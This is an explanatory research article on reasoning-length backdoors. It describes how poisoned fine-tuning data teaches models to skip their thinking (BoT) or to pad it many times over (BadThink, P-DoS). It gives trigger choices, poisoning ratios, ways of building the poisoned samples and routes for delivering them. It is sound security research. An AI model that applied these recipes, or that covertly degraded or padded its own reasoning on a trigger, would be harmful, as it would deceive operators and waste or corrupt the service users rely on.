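# Backdoors that shorten or lengthen the reasoning of reasoning models

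## What are thinking tokens, and what is a backdoor?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 is the best-known early example, and open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ followed it. The written reasoning usually improves answers to hard problems, but it also makes them slower and more expensive because the model has to generate every word of it. A reasoning-length backdoor is a hidden behaviour that changes the length of this reasoning when a particular word or phrase appears in the input. The model either skips the reasoning and answers at once or extends it to many times its normal length. On all other inputs the model behaves as usual. Since 2025 researchers have demonstrated both effects on open models.

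### Tokens and thinking traces

A language model reads and writes text in short chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. The model writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Each new token takes another pass through the network, so the number of tokens in a response is a fair first measure of the computation needed to produce it.

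A reasoning model outputs a thinking trace and then a final answer. Markers called thinking delimiters open and close the trace. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ use tags built on the word "think", while the open model Marco-o1 uses tags built on "Thought". Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *To Think or Not to Think* that this formatting lets an application show users the answer and hide the trace, and lets developers score the two separately during training. The model generates the closing marker like any other token, so the length of the trace depends on when the model generates it.

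Companies differ in whether they let customers see the trace. The hosting company Together AI returns the trace and the answer in separate fields, according to its *Reasoning* guide, so customers can read both. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from developers but bills for them as output, and says a request usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of them. Customers can set a level of reasoning effort and cap the total number of tokens the model generates. A cap on the tokens a model may use for thinking is called a thinking budget.

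Models tend to do better on difficult mathematics and programming when they use more thinking tokens, a finding researchers call "test-time scaling." In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Marco-o1 with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the ordinary model it was built from, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a larger mathematics benchmark. Marco-o1's accuracy was 17% higher, but it wrote 2.66 times as many tokens and took 4.08 times as long.

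Marco-o1 is an old model, and the comparison is a little rough because the two models differ in their training as well as in how much they write. A separate study, *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), prompted reasoning models to think less. Responses with no thinking at all were shorter but less accurate, while responses that kept some thinking were shorter and about as accurate as before. So more thinking does not always give a better answer, and a model can use thousands of tokens on a question that needed fifty. Both backdoors exploit an asymmetry, since removing the trace entirely seems to damage the answer, while lengthening it mostly makes the response more expensive.

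### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned samples

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model through training, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or token sequence. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that target reasoning, traces the idea to computer vision, where attackers taught models to associate a planted pattern with a label they chose.

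Hu and colleagues distinguish explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, which are a style of writing or a type of sentence structure. Attackers want a trigger that readers won't notice and that ordinary users won't type by accident, but these goals can conflict. In *BoT*, Zhu and colleagues tried a string of 20 unrelated tokens, which a person reading the prompt would probably notice, and the phrase "What do you think?", which nobody would notice but an innocent user might type. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to meet both goals with ordinary requests, such as a request to check the reasoning, written in oddly stilted vocabulary. These look like a real user's instructions, but few people would type them by accident.

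The backdoor gets into the model through examples. A normal training example for a reasoning model has three parts: a question x, a thinking trace r and a correct answer y. A poisoned sample is an example that pairs a triggered input with the behaviour the attacker wants. For the attacks here it looks like this:

(x + trigger, r′, y)

where r′ is a replacement trace, either empty or bloated. The answer y is the same as before. This is an unusual feature of these attacks: the attacker doesn't need to put a single wrong answer into the data, and a reviewer who checked every answer against a key would find nothing amiss. The attacker mixes the poisoned samples with clean ones, which still have their full traces and no trigger, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour on normal inputs.

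The poisoning ratio is the share of the fine-tuning set that is poisoned:

poisoning ratio = poisoned samples / (poisoned samples + clean samples)

*BoT* used a ratio of 0.5 with 200 poisoned samples, which implies a set of only 400 examples. Liu and colleagues tried ratios from 0.1 to 0.4. These ratios describe the small set of examples used to adjust a finished model, not the much larger body of text on which its developers first trained it. Whether an attacker could reach such a ratio in practice depends on how much of that small set the attacker controls.

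Some attacks change the length of a model's reasoning without using a backdoor. Liu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack, OverThink, which hides time-consuming decoy puzzles in documents that a model may retrieve while answering. OverThink doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the extra thinking stops once somebody removes the puzzles. A backdoor is stored in the weights, so any copy of them contains it.

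### Three ways to adjust a finished model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to some purpose. Developers routinely do it for legitimate reasons, and the attacks use the same methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to make the example responses more probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability. With enough examples of one kind of response to one kind of prompt, the model learns to respond that way to that kind of prompt.

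Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the one marked as better relative to the other. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization*, the method suits goals such as the right tone in a chat message, where there is no single correct text to imitate. A setting called beta controls how closely the model sticks to its earlier behaviour during this training.

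Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computation needed for either kind of training. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers that correct them. In *BoT* the correction had rank 16, a measure of its size. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Together AI uses LoRA by default when customers fine-tune reasoning models, and tells them to expect that training a model with 8 billion parameters on a few thousand examples will take 10 to 30 minutes. An attacker who can get at the data or the weights therefore does not need much computing power.

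### How the poison gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is through public data. Many developers fine-tune on datasets that strangers have posted online, and an attacker can post such a dataset or add poisoned rows to one. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a fraction of the fine-tuning data and nothing else. The victim chooses the model, trains it and hosts the result, and the attacker later sends the trigger to the victim's service as an ordinary customer. This assumption requires the least access, but it also makes a high poisoning ratio hardest to reach. Someone who contributes a few rows to a popular dataset controls only a small part of it, and those rows may be filtered out or diluted when the victim combines several datasets.

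A tampered model on a public hub gives the attacker far more control. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model to plant a backdoor and uploads the weights to a site like Hugging Face. When an application developer builds a service on that model, the attacker can send the service queries containing the trigger. The attacker fully controls the fine-tuning, including the poisoning ratio, but not the machines or settings the developer uses afterwards. The difficulty is getting a developer to choose the attacker's copy over the original or the many other variants.

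Many legitimate models reach users the same way. When the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model in July 2026, it put the full weights on Hugging Face and let customers fine-tune the model further, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In the last phase of training, the company had also used data generated by other firms' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Nothing about the release suggests tampering, but it shows how a model can depend on data from one company, weights from another and adjustments by a third party, none of which the user sees.

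The remaining route is a fine-tuning service, a company that trains models on data its customers send in. In *BadThink*, the attacker is an insider at the service who tampers with an honest customer's data. The customer gets back a model that seems to work, deploys it, and later receives triggered queries from the insider or an accomplice. In *BoT*, the attacker is a customer who uploads a poisoned dataset to a service that tunes a closed model. The company that owns the model runs the training and doesn't hand over the weights. The attacker then builds an application on the model, which puts its users at risk, and may well control what goes into their prompts.

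The second version is barely practical against OpenAI's models, because OpenAI is winding down self-service fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The service was never well suited to this attack. OpenAI offers DPO only on its GPT-4.1 models, which do not write thinking traces. For reasoning models, its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a method in which a customer-supplied grader scores the model's own responses, so there is no obvious place to insert an empty or bloated trace. However, OpenAI's safety checks on fine-tuned models do not cover abnormally long or short responses, only 13 categories of harmful content such as harassment and instructions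 for self-harm.

Other services remain open, and some ask for the kind of data that these attacks corrupt. In its *Reasoning fine-tuning* guide, Together AI tells customers to supply a thinking trace with each answer, and warns that training a reasoning model without traces can degrade its ability to reason. Thinking Machines has added Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, to *Tinker*, its fine-tuning service, which is now open to anyone. Hu and colleagues object that most attacks of this type require access to fine-tuning data, which real training pipelines usually restrict. Their objection is fair for a large lab's internal pipeline, but much weaker for open models, because anyone can fine-tune them and publish the result.

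### What the attacker wants

A thinking-skip backdoor makes the model answer with an empty thinking trace, which the attacker hopes will make the answers worse. Hu and colleagues class this as process manipulation, as distinct from content manipulation, in which a conventional backdoor makes the model recommend a particular product or give a particular wrong label. The attacker doesn't choose the wrong answer and can't be sure there will be one, because the model may get an easy question right without any reasoning. The damage is greatest on the hard problems that people pay for a reasoning model to solve.

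An attacker who types the trigger into his own query gets a bad answer and harms nobody else. To harm other people, he needs the trigger to end up in their prompts, either because it is a common phrase or because software between the user and the model adds it. Zhu and colleagues require a trigger that users will find hard to notice, which fits the second possibility.

An overthinking backdoor makes the thinking trace much longer than the question needs. The aim is to waste the service operator's computing, so the attacker can send the trigger himself. Yi and colleagues set three conditions for the attack: the triggered trace should be far longer than the normal one, the answers should stay about as accurate, and the trigger should pass for a harmless part of the user's prompt. The accuracy condition distinguishes this attack from older poisoning that makes a model produce endless text. An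 operator would spot endless text quickly, but a correct answer that takes ten times as long looks like ordinary server delay. The usual measure is the inflation ratio, the length of the triggered trace divided by the length of the normal trace, so a trace that grows from 500 tokens to 5,000 has an inflation ratio of 10.

Papers on both attacks also report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires, but they define firing differently. In *BoT*, a success is a response with no tokens between the thinking delimiters. Liu and colleagues count a trace as a success if it is more than twice as long as the median trace without the trigger. Under the second definition, a 100% rate could mean that the operator's costs double or that they rise twentyfold, so the rate means little without the inflation ratio.

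## How does poisoned data teach a model to skip its thinking?

The best-documented thinking-skip backdoor is BoT ("Breaking of Thought"). Zhu and colleagues first described it in February 2025, then published a longer version with new experiments at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The method barely changed, but the measured damage was much smaller in the second version. In the first, the trigger reduced DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 93.0% to 25.0%, a relative loss of about 73%. In the second, the same model lost only 27.5%. The trigger emptied the thinking trace on nearly every question in both versions, so the empty trace alone can't explain how bad the answers get.

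### Building the poisoned set

The attacker starts from ordinary training examples for a reasoning model and leaves some of them as they are. To poison the others, the attacker adds the trigger to the question and deletes the trace, which leaves the two thinking delimiters side by side:

clean sample: x → open, r, close, y

poisoned sample: x + trigger → open, close, y

Here x, r and y again stand for the question, the trace and the answer, and "open" and "close" are the delimiters. The attacker only has to write the trigger.

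In supervised fine-tuning, clean and poisoned responses both begin with the opening delimiter. The next token is the first word of the reasoning if the question is ordinary, and the closing delimiter if the question contains the trigger. The questions are otherwise alike, so only the trigger predicts which token comes next, and the model learns to rely on it. Wu, a co-author of the work, calls this a shortcut between the trigger and the pair of delimiters in the talk *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*. After writing the closing delimiter, the model writes an answer, as it would after any finished trace.

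The preference-data variant uses DPO. Both responses in a pair contain the same answer, but one has the full trace and the other has an empty one. The attacker marks the response with the full trace as the winner for a clean question and the response with the empty trace as the winner for a triggered one. Because the answers are identical, training can only reward the presence or absence of the trace. DPO shows the model a response to avoid for both kinds of question, which supervised fine-tuning never does. That is probably why DPO worked slightly better, with a success rate about 3 points higher on average in the first version.

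A week after releasing R1, DeepSeek changed the template that wraps a user's message so that the opening thinking delimiter is already in place when the model starts to write, which forces it to begin thinking. Zhu and colleagues adapted by starting the poisoned responses with the closing delimiter. On the smallest R1 model (1.5 billion parameters), the trigger then worked on 99.4% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 97.6% under the old template.

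Training the backdoor takes little computing power. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter R1 on the poisoned set took nine minutes on one consumer graphics card, and DPO on the same model took 46 minutes on two workstation cards.

### Results of the first version

The first version used 200 poisoned samples at a ratio of 0.5 and tested five open models: three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, Marco-o1 and QwQ. It reported the attack success rate and "clean accuracy", which measures the share of untriggered questions on which the model still writes a trace, not the share it answers correctly.

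After supervised fine-tuning with the phrase "What do you think?" as the trigger, DeepSeek-R1-7B skipped its thinking on 97.7% of triggered inputs and kept it on 97.4% of the others. QwQ skipped its thinking on 94.7% of triggered inputs and Marco-o1 on 97.4%. The average output of DeepSeek-R1-7B fell from 1,487 tokens to 18. The 18-token average is a little odd, because the 2.3% of failures would add about 34 tokens by themselves if their traces were of normal length. Either those traces were short or the researchers left them out of the average.

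The researchers also tested whether an attacker needs a backdoor at all by asking the models to answer without thinking. This worked 0% of the time on QwQ and all three sizes of R1, and their outputs were only a little shorter than usual. Marco-o1 obeyed on 56.2% of questions. In the later version, the researchers gave two small R1 models a more explicit instruction, which they followed 2.5% and 3.4% of the time. They also put ten worked examples in the prompt, five of which had a trigger and no reasoning trace, but the models never copied the pattern. These reasoning models had evidently learned to think first whatever the prompt said, and changing their weights stopped them much more reliably than asking.

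The researchers used four sets of problems to test how the missing trace affected the answers. MGSM contains grade-school word problems, here in English. MATH-500 contains a mix of competition mathematics problems. AIME 2024 contains 30 much harder problems from an American competition for strong high-school students, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The table gives the percentage of problems that the backdoored models answered correctly after supervised fine-tuning, first without the trigger and then with it.

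| Model | MGSM | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94.0 → 15.2 | 93.0 → 25.0 | 53.3 → 16.7 | 32.1 → 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 92.6 → 27.6 | 91.8 → 58.6 | 66.7 → 13.3 | 50.0 → 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 95.0 → 39.2 | 93.2 → 30.6 | 63.3 → 20.0 | 51.8 → 17.9 |
| Marco-o1 | 80.4 → 28.8 | 89.0 → 23.8 | 16.7 → 10.0 | 23.2 → 7.1 |
| QwQ | 94.4 → 39.2 | 87.0 → 35.8 | 33.3 → 10.0 | 37.5 → 14.3 |

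The losses on the first two sets are large and consistent. The other two sets are small, so their figures are less precise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and every LiveCodeBench score in the table is a multiple of 1/56, which suggests that the test used only 56 programming problems.

Without the trigger, the backdoored models did about as well as the originals. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 93.0% on MATH-500, against 92.8% before the attack. AIME is a possible exception, where QwQ fell from 50.0% to 33.3% and the 32-billion-parameter R1 fell from 72.6% to 63.3%. These drops, about five problems for QwQ and three for R1, could be chance, but they could also mean that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples slightly harms a model's performance on hard problems. The "clean accuracy" figure would not reveal that harm, because a model can write a full trace and still get the answer wrong.

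### Does the loss depend on difficulty?

The first version sorted its mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty. The trigger reduced DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy by 3.2% in relative terms on basic problems and by 82.7% on expert problems. The researchers concluded that models can often solve simple tasks without extended reasoning but depend on it for hard ones. They also suggested that users might deliberately use the trigger to save time on easy questions.

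This is plausible, but the results on the four problem sets don't fit it well. MGSM is the easiest of the three mathematics sets, yet DeepSeek-R1-7B lost 84% of its accuracy there, compared with 73% on MATH-500 and 69% on AIME. The problems in the basic band can't have been much like those in MGSM. The loss on MGSM was likely so large because a grade-school word problem, though easy with a pencil, takes several calculations in a row. A model that has to give the result in its first few words must do all of them without writing anything down. The number of steps probably matters more than the grade level of the material.

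The paper's printed examples show how little the models wrote when the trigger was present. Asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", Marco-o1 and QwQ each replied in one sentence that there are two, and DeepSeek-R1-7B replied that there are four. (The correct count is three, although the paper's answer key gives two.) On a geometry problem whose answer is 17, the three models gave 10, 36 and 13, with no derivation. On a Chinese word problem about cars in a traffic jam, with the English trigger at the end, all three immediately answered 10, but the correct answer is 5. Without the trigger, Marco-o1 worked through all three questions at length and got them right.

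### How much poison, and which trigger

The researchers varied the poisoning ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 in both versions. In the first, they used Marco-o1. With few poisoned samples, the model kept its thinking on clean questions but often failed to respond to the trigger. With many, it responded to the trigger but also began to skip its thinking on clean questions. A ratio of about 0.5 gave the best balance. In the later version, they repeated the test on the smallest R1 model. The success rate fell below 80% at ratios under 0.2, and they chose 0.4.

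A ratio of 0.4 or 0.5 is very high for an attacker who can only slip rows into somebody else's data. Wu says in the talk that the attack changes the training data "with a very small ratio", which doesn't match the main experiments in either version. Wu's description matches one result in the appendix of the later version, where Zhu and colleagues used a string of 20 unrelated tokens as the trigger. At a ratio of 0.1 (40 poisoned rows in a set of 400), this trigger worked on 100% of questions in both models they tried, and both models kept their thinking on 100% of clean questions.

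The ratio an attacker needs depends heavily on the trigger. A string of nonsense almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the model can learn quickly what it means. The model has already seen the common words in "What do you think?" in many contexts, so it needs more examples to learn a special meaning for the phrase. At a ratio of 0.5, the trigger hardly mattered. In the first version, random tokens beat the ordinary phrase by only 0.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the model.

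Two smaller tests on Marco-o1 varied the trigger's length and position. Random triggers of up to 80 tokens generally worked better than ones of 20. Putting the trigger at the end of the question worked marginally better than at the start.

These experiments did not vary the size of the fine-tuning set. Both versions used about 400 examples, which is very few for a real project. Forty nonsense rows were enough among 400, but it is unclear whether forty would be enough among 40,000 or whether the attacker would need 4,000. This matters more for poisoned public datasets than for tampered models.

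### Why the later version found less damage

The later version covers eight open models, with a set of 400 samples and a ratio of 0.4. Measured by skipped traces, the attack was if anything stronger than before. Under supervised fine-tuning, seven of the eight models skipped their thinking on at least 99.8% of triggered MATH-500 questions, including DeepSeek-R1-7B and QwQ at 100%. The smallest R1 model skipped it on 97.6%.

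The effect on length and accuracy looks different, though. Zhu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-7B's token count on MATH-500 fell by 88.2% and its accuracy by 27.5%, both relative to the original model. The original model averaged 3,298 tokens and 93.0% accuracy on these problems, so the triggered model must have averaged about 389 tokens and scored about 67%. In the first version, the equivalent figures were 18 tokens and 25.0%.

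When a 389-token response has an empty trace, its tokens must be in the answer. That is enough room for a short worked solution, which would explain the better accuracy. The model would still be reasoning in writing, but after the closing delimiter instead of before it.

The other models that appear in both versions can be compared in the same way, except QwQ, because the first version cites the preview released in 2024 and the later one cites QwQ-32B from March 2025. For the remaining four, the table gives average output length and MATH-500 accuracy on triggered questions after supervised fine-tuning. The later version's figures are the original models' results multiplied by the reported changes.

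| Model | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 16 tokens, 24.8% | 389 tokens, 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 250 tokens, 57.0% | 395 tokens, 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 47 tokens, 29.6% | 391 tokens, 70.4% |
| Marco-o1 | 14 tokens, 20.0% | 28 tokens, 16.8% |

Accuracy was clearly higher where the model wrote more. Where it wrote fewer than 50 tokens, it got at most 30% of the problems right, and where it wrote 250 or more, it got at least 57%. The match is imperfect because the first version's figures are for the random trigger and the later version's are for the ordinary phrase. The first version's lengths also seem to have been measured on its own validation questions, not on MATH-500. In the first version, the 14-billion-parameter R1 wrote the longest outputs and also lost the least accuracy on MATH-500.

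The most likely cause of the change is the training data. For the later version, Zhu and colleagues built the poisoned set for every model except Marco-o1 from R1-Distill-SFT, a dataset of responses that DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote. For Marco-o1 they used OpenO1-SFT, which matches that model's format. The first version very probably used OpenO1-SFT for every model. Its printed responses from DeepSeek-R1-7B and QwQ contain tags with the words "Thought" and "Output", as in OpenO1-SFT and Marco-o1, while both models normally use tags with the word "think".

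The poisoned samples remove the reasoning trace but keep the answer from the original example, so the form of that answer affects what the model learns to write when it skips its thinking. R1 models tend to write up their solution again after the trace. In the later version's appendix, for example, the original R1 adds a four-step explanation after it has finished thinking about "strawberry". A model trained on such answers without the traces learns to skip the trace and then explain its solution. In the first version's examples, Marco-o1 usually closes its trace and gives the result in a single line, so a model trained on those answers without the traces learns to give only the result.

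Marco-o1 works as a rough control. The later version kept the OpenO1-SFT data only for this model, which was also the only one that still wrote bare answers and lost most of its accuracy (76.7% in relative terms). The seven models trained on the R1 data lost 22% to 34%.

Some evidence points the other way. The appendix of the later version prints two triggered responses, both short. The smallest R1 model describes the rule of a number sequence in a couple of sentences and wrongly gives 27 as the first term above 125. DeepSeek-R1-7B answers a question about polynomials with only three wrong numbers. If most responses looked like this, a few runaway ones could still produce the average length. Zhu and colleagues capped each response at 30,000 tokens, so for DeepSeek-R1-7B it would be enough for about one response in 80 to reach the cap. However, runaway responses are rarely correct, so they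 would not explain how accuracy rose from 25% to 67%.

The DPO results are mixed too. In the later version, the 32-billion-parameter R1 wrote about 171 tokens with 46% accuracy after DPO, compared with 391 tokens and 70% accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. That fits the idea that longer answers preserve accuracy. But in the first version, the same model averaged 420 tokens after DPO with the random trigger and got only 32.0% of MATH-500 right. Perhaps the model used those tokens for something other than useful steps, or perhaps the validation questions drew longer answers than MATH-500 did.

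The later version also used a slightly lower poisoning ratio, a smaller LoRA correction and probably a different scoring method, since the original Marco-o1 gets 93.2% on MATH-500 in the first version and 72.0% in the later one. None of these changes seems likely to triple the accuracy of some models while leaving Marco-o1 as badly damaged as before, but Marco-o1 also differs from the R1 family in its size and original training. The two versions leave the question open. Neither reports how many triggered answers contained worked steps or compares the same model trained on each dataset with everything else held fixed, though either test would be easy to run.

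If this explanation is right, much of the harm depends on how the answers in the poisoned data are worded. The standard success rate doesn't capture this, because it only measures whether the trace was empty. The two backdoored versions of DeepSeek-R1-7B have almost the same success rate, although one gets about a quarter of MATH-500 right and the other about two thirds.

### Hard problems suffer either way

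Longer answers did not help on AIME. In the later version, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 17 of the 30 problems (56.7%) without the backdoor and 5 (16.7%) with the trigger. The first version's model also scored 16.7%. Triggered responses in the later version averaged roughly 1,000 tokens, so the model was apparently still writing a good deal after the empty trace. The original model used about 12,000 tokens.

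The other models trained on the R1 data show the same split, with losses of 71% to 90% on AIME. So the researchers' claim about difficulty is much better supported in the later version than in the first. A few hundred tokens of working are enough for most MATH-500 problems. AIME problems often need the model to try an approach, abandon it when it fails and start again, and a written-up solution leaves little room for that. Answering with no working lowers accuracy on both kinds of problem and on grade-school arithmetic.

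*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) introduces a prompting method that gets reasoning models to skip the explicit thinking stage without a backdoor. It scores them by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. As k grows, models that skip the stage do as well as or better than the same models with thinking on, while using far fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured pass@1, a single attempt, which is the right measure for most victims of the attack because they ask once and act on the answer. Someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on code, could ask several times and recover some of the accuracy lost to the backdoor.

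### Open models only, and no replication so far

All the models in both versions have public weights. According to the first version, no company offered fine-tuning for closed reasoning models at the time, so the researchers could not try the attack on OpenAI's o1. The later version adds that the attacker has to know which delimiters the model uses. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind the current frontier. No other team appears to have published a replication on these or newer models.

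It isn't clear whether stronger models would be harder to attack. In the first version, the random trigger's success rate fell as the R1 models grew, from 98.0% at 7 billion parameters to 95.7% at 14 billion and 93.9% at 32 billion, and the researchers suggested that larger models might reason more robustly. That trend disappeared in the later version. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BackdoorLLM, a general benchmark of backdoor attacks, found models with stronger reasoning more vulnerable. A difference of a few points between three sizes of one model family is weak evidence against the benchmark's finding.

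Later attacks mostly leave the trace in place. Hu and colleagues point out that an empty trace helps the attacker, because a defence that looks for faulty logic has nothing to inspect. But anyone with access to the trace will notice that it is missing, and the attacker can't control which wrong answer the model gives.

*MirageBackdoor* (2026) tries to remove both weaknesses by making the model "Think Well but Answer Wrong". When triggered, the model is meant to write a normal-looking trace and then give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. The attack assumes that the attacker publishes a poisoned model as a high-quality download, as in the tampered-hub version of BoT. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can attach to a model as an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, to alter both the reasoning and the final output.

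*Thought-Transfer* (2026) is closer to BoT in how it delivers the poison. It cites BoT and poisons the training data while keeping the original questions, the main structure of the reasoning and the correct answers. It argues that earlier attacks are easier to detect because they tie triggers to flawed reasoning and wrong answers. This is only partly true of BoT. Its poisoned samples have correct answers and no flawed reasoning, but their reasoning traces are empty, which a simple search of the dataset would find. All three 2026 papers propose new attacks rather than rerunning BoT on newer models.

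## How does poisoned data make a model's reasoning many times longer?

A poisoned model can waste computation by doing more work on each input or by writing more tokens. The earliest poisoning attack of this kind made image classifiers do more work on each picture. Later attacks made language models write until they hit the maximum output length, which uses a lot of computation but is easy to notice. BadThink, which Liu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, is designed to be less conspicuous by producing a long thinking trace that ends on its own and leads to the right answer. Its triggered traces were up to 64 times as long as normal. The answers mostly stayed correct on the two largest models but were often wrong on the smaller ones.

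### Sponge poisoning

Some AI chips save time and energy by skipping any multiplication in which one of the numbers is zero. This helps a lot because many neurons in a network output zero on any given input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed how to train a network so that more of its neurons fire, which leaves the chip less to skip. The attacker changes what training tries to minimise:

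error on all training examples − λ × number of neurons that fire on the attacker's examples

The error term keeps the model accurate, and λ sets how hard training pushes the neurons to fire. The trained network makes nearly the same predictions as a clean one but uses more energy on every input, without needing a trigger. The attacker has to interfere with the training process, for example as a contractor who trains the model for the victim.

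Sponge poisoning doesn't lengthen a model's output, so it is only loosely related to the overthinking backdoor. A language model's energy use and delay depend mainly on the number of tokens it processes and generates. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, inputs designed to waste energy often raised both about thirtyfold, mostly by increasing the number of tokens. The survey therefore puts sponge poisoning and backdoors that lengthen text in separate categories.

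Other researchers use the name "sponge poisoning" more loosely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sponge-poisoning backdoor that lengthens a language model's output. It credits the backdoor to Cinà and colleagues, but their paper is about firing neurons. P-DoS ("poisoning-based denial of service") is a better documented precedent for lengthening text.

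### Text that never ends

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, first gave seven models 125 requests for long outputs, such as repeating a word 16,000 times or writing a 16,000-word article. The models either refused or stopped early, and their outputs averaged under about 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest response it saw in fine-tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine ordinary examples and one long, repetitive one, whose length they varied. The longer that example was, the more the model wrote when asked to repeat something, but its responses to other kinds of requests for long text did not change.

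The attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service follows from this. The service required at least ten examples, so Gao and colleagues supplied nine clean ones and one with a repetitive response that ran to the model's maximum output of 16,384 tokens. The job cost less than $1. They then sent 100 requests to repeat a character many times. GPT-4o, which had averaged 488.9 tokens after fine-tuning on ten clean examples, produced 16,384 tokens every time. GPT-4o mini went from 584.2 tokens to the same limit. GPT-4's grades for the quality of responses to ordinary prompts barely changed.

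These numbers make the attack's effect look larger than it is. The attack has no hidden trigger, and the test prompts asked for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions, so running to the limit was close to what they requested. After the attack, the model no longer ended its output early. The researchers also report that it ran to the limit whatever number they requested, so its output length no longer depended on that number.

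The method worked only for text with a simple pattern. The model averaged 1,432.7 tokens even on the instructions used in training when the single poisoned example was a long article, and 157.3 when it was source code. Both formats still failed with five poisoned examples out of ten. A model can learn to continue "A A A" from one example because the next token is always easy to predict. Long, varied prose is much harder to implant, and BadThink needed many more examples to do it.

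For open models, Gao and colleagues built a backdoor with the trigger "in 2025 year". A language model stops writing when it generates a special end-of-text token, which normally ends every training response. The researchers removed this token from the poisoned samples, which made up 1% of the data. This alone had almost no effect. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat averaged 134.6 tokens on triggered prompts, compared with 135.3 without any poison, presumably because the other 99% of the data still taught it to stop. When the poisoned responses also consisted of short repeating patterns, the average rose to about 4,500 tokens.

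The strongest version also changed the training objective to penalise the end-of-text token at every position in the poisoned samples. The same model then ran to the 16,384-token limit every time. This version requires control of the training process, so it suits an attacker who publishes a tampered model. The repeating patterns need only poisoned data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the repeated-letter attack still produced outputs averaging 3,886.5 tokens. The fine-tuning set was Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 examples, so 0.1% is roughly 50 rows. BoT left open whether a few dozen poisoned rows can still have an effect in a large dataset. This result partly answers that question by showing that they can, at least for a behaviour as simple as repeating a letter.

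Endless text is easy to notice because it doesn't answer the question. In one printed sample, a triggered question about the capital of France gets a row of As. A user would complain immediately, and the provider would see many responses of exactly the maximum length in its logs. A simple check for repeated text would also find them. The provider's output limit also limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of output "unbounded drift" and contrast it with "overthinking", in which the model stays on the task and stops normally but writes far more than it needs to.

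### Two ways to pad a thinking trace

In BadThink, the attacker replaces a normal thinking trace r with a longer trace r′ and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of making r′.

The simple method repeats the original reasoning k times, with a linking phrase such as "Let's re-evaluate" between the copies:

r′ = r + link + r + link + … + r

The other method puts a long passage R in front of the original reasoning:

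r′ = R + r

The passage has to sound like the start of careful reasoning but contain no actual steps. It can't mention a particular question, because the attacker writes one passage for the whole dataset. The real reasoning follows it, so the model still learns to solve the problem before answering.

An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, writes the passage and also judges it. The attacker shows it some normal traces from the dataset and asks for a long paragraph in the same style. GPT-4o then gives each candidate two marks between 0 and 1, one for how well it matches the normal traces in content and style (coherence) and one for how naturally it reads (fluency). The total score is

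S(R) = 0.6 × coherence + 0.4 × fluency

In each round the attacker generates eight candidate passages and keeps the best three seen so far. The attacker gives GPT-4o these three, with their scores and some criticism, and asks it to write better ones. After three rounds the attacker takes the passage with the highest score. The idea comes from genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by repeatedly selecting the best and producing variations on them.

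This loop is weak because GPT-4o scores its own writing, so a high score shows only that GPT-4o rates that writing highly. The score also doesn't measure whether a model trained on the passage can still answer questions, which Liu and colleagues tested separately on the trained models.

### How long is the passage?

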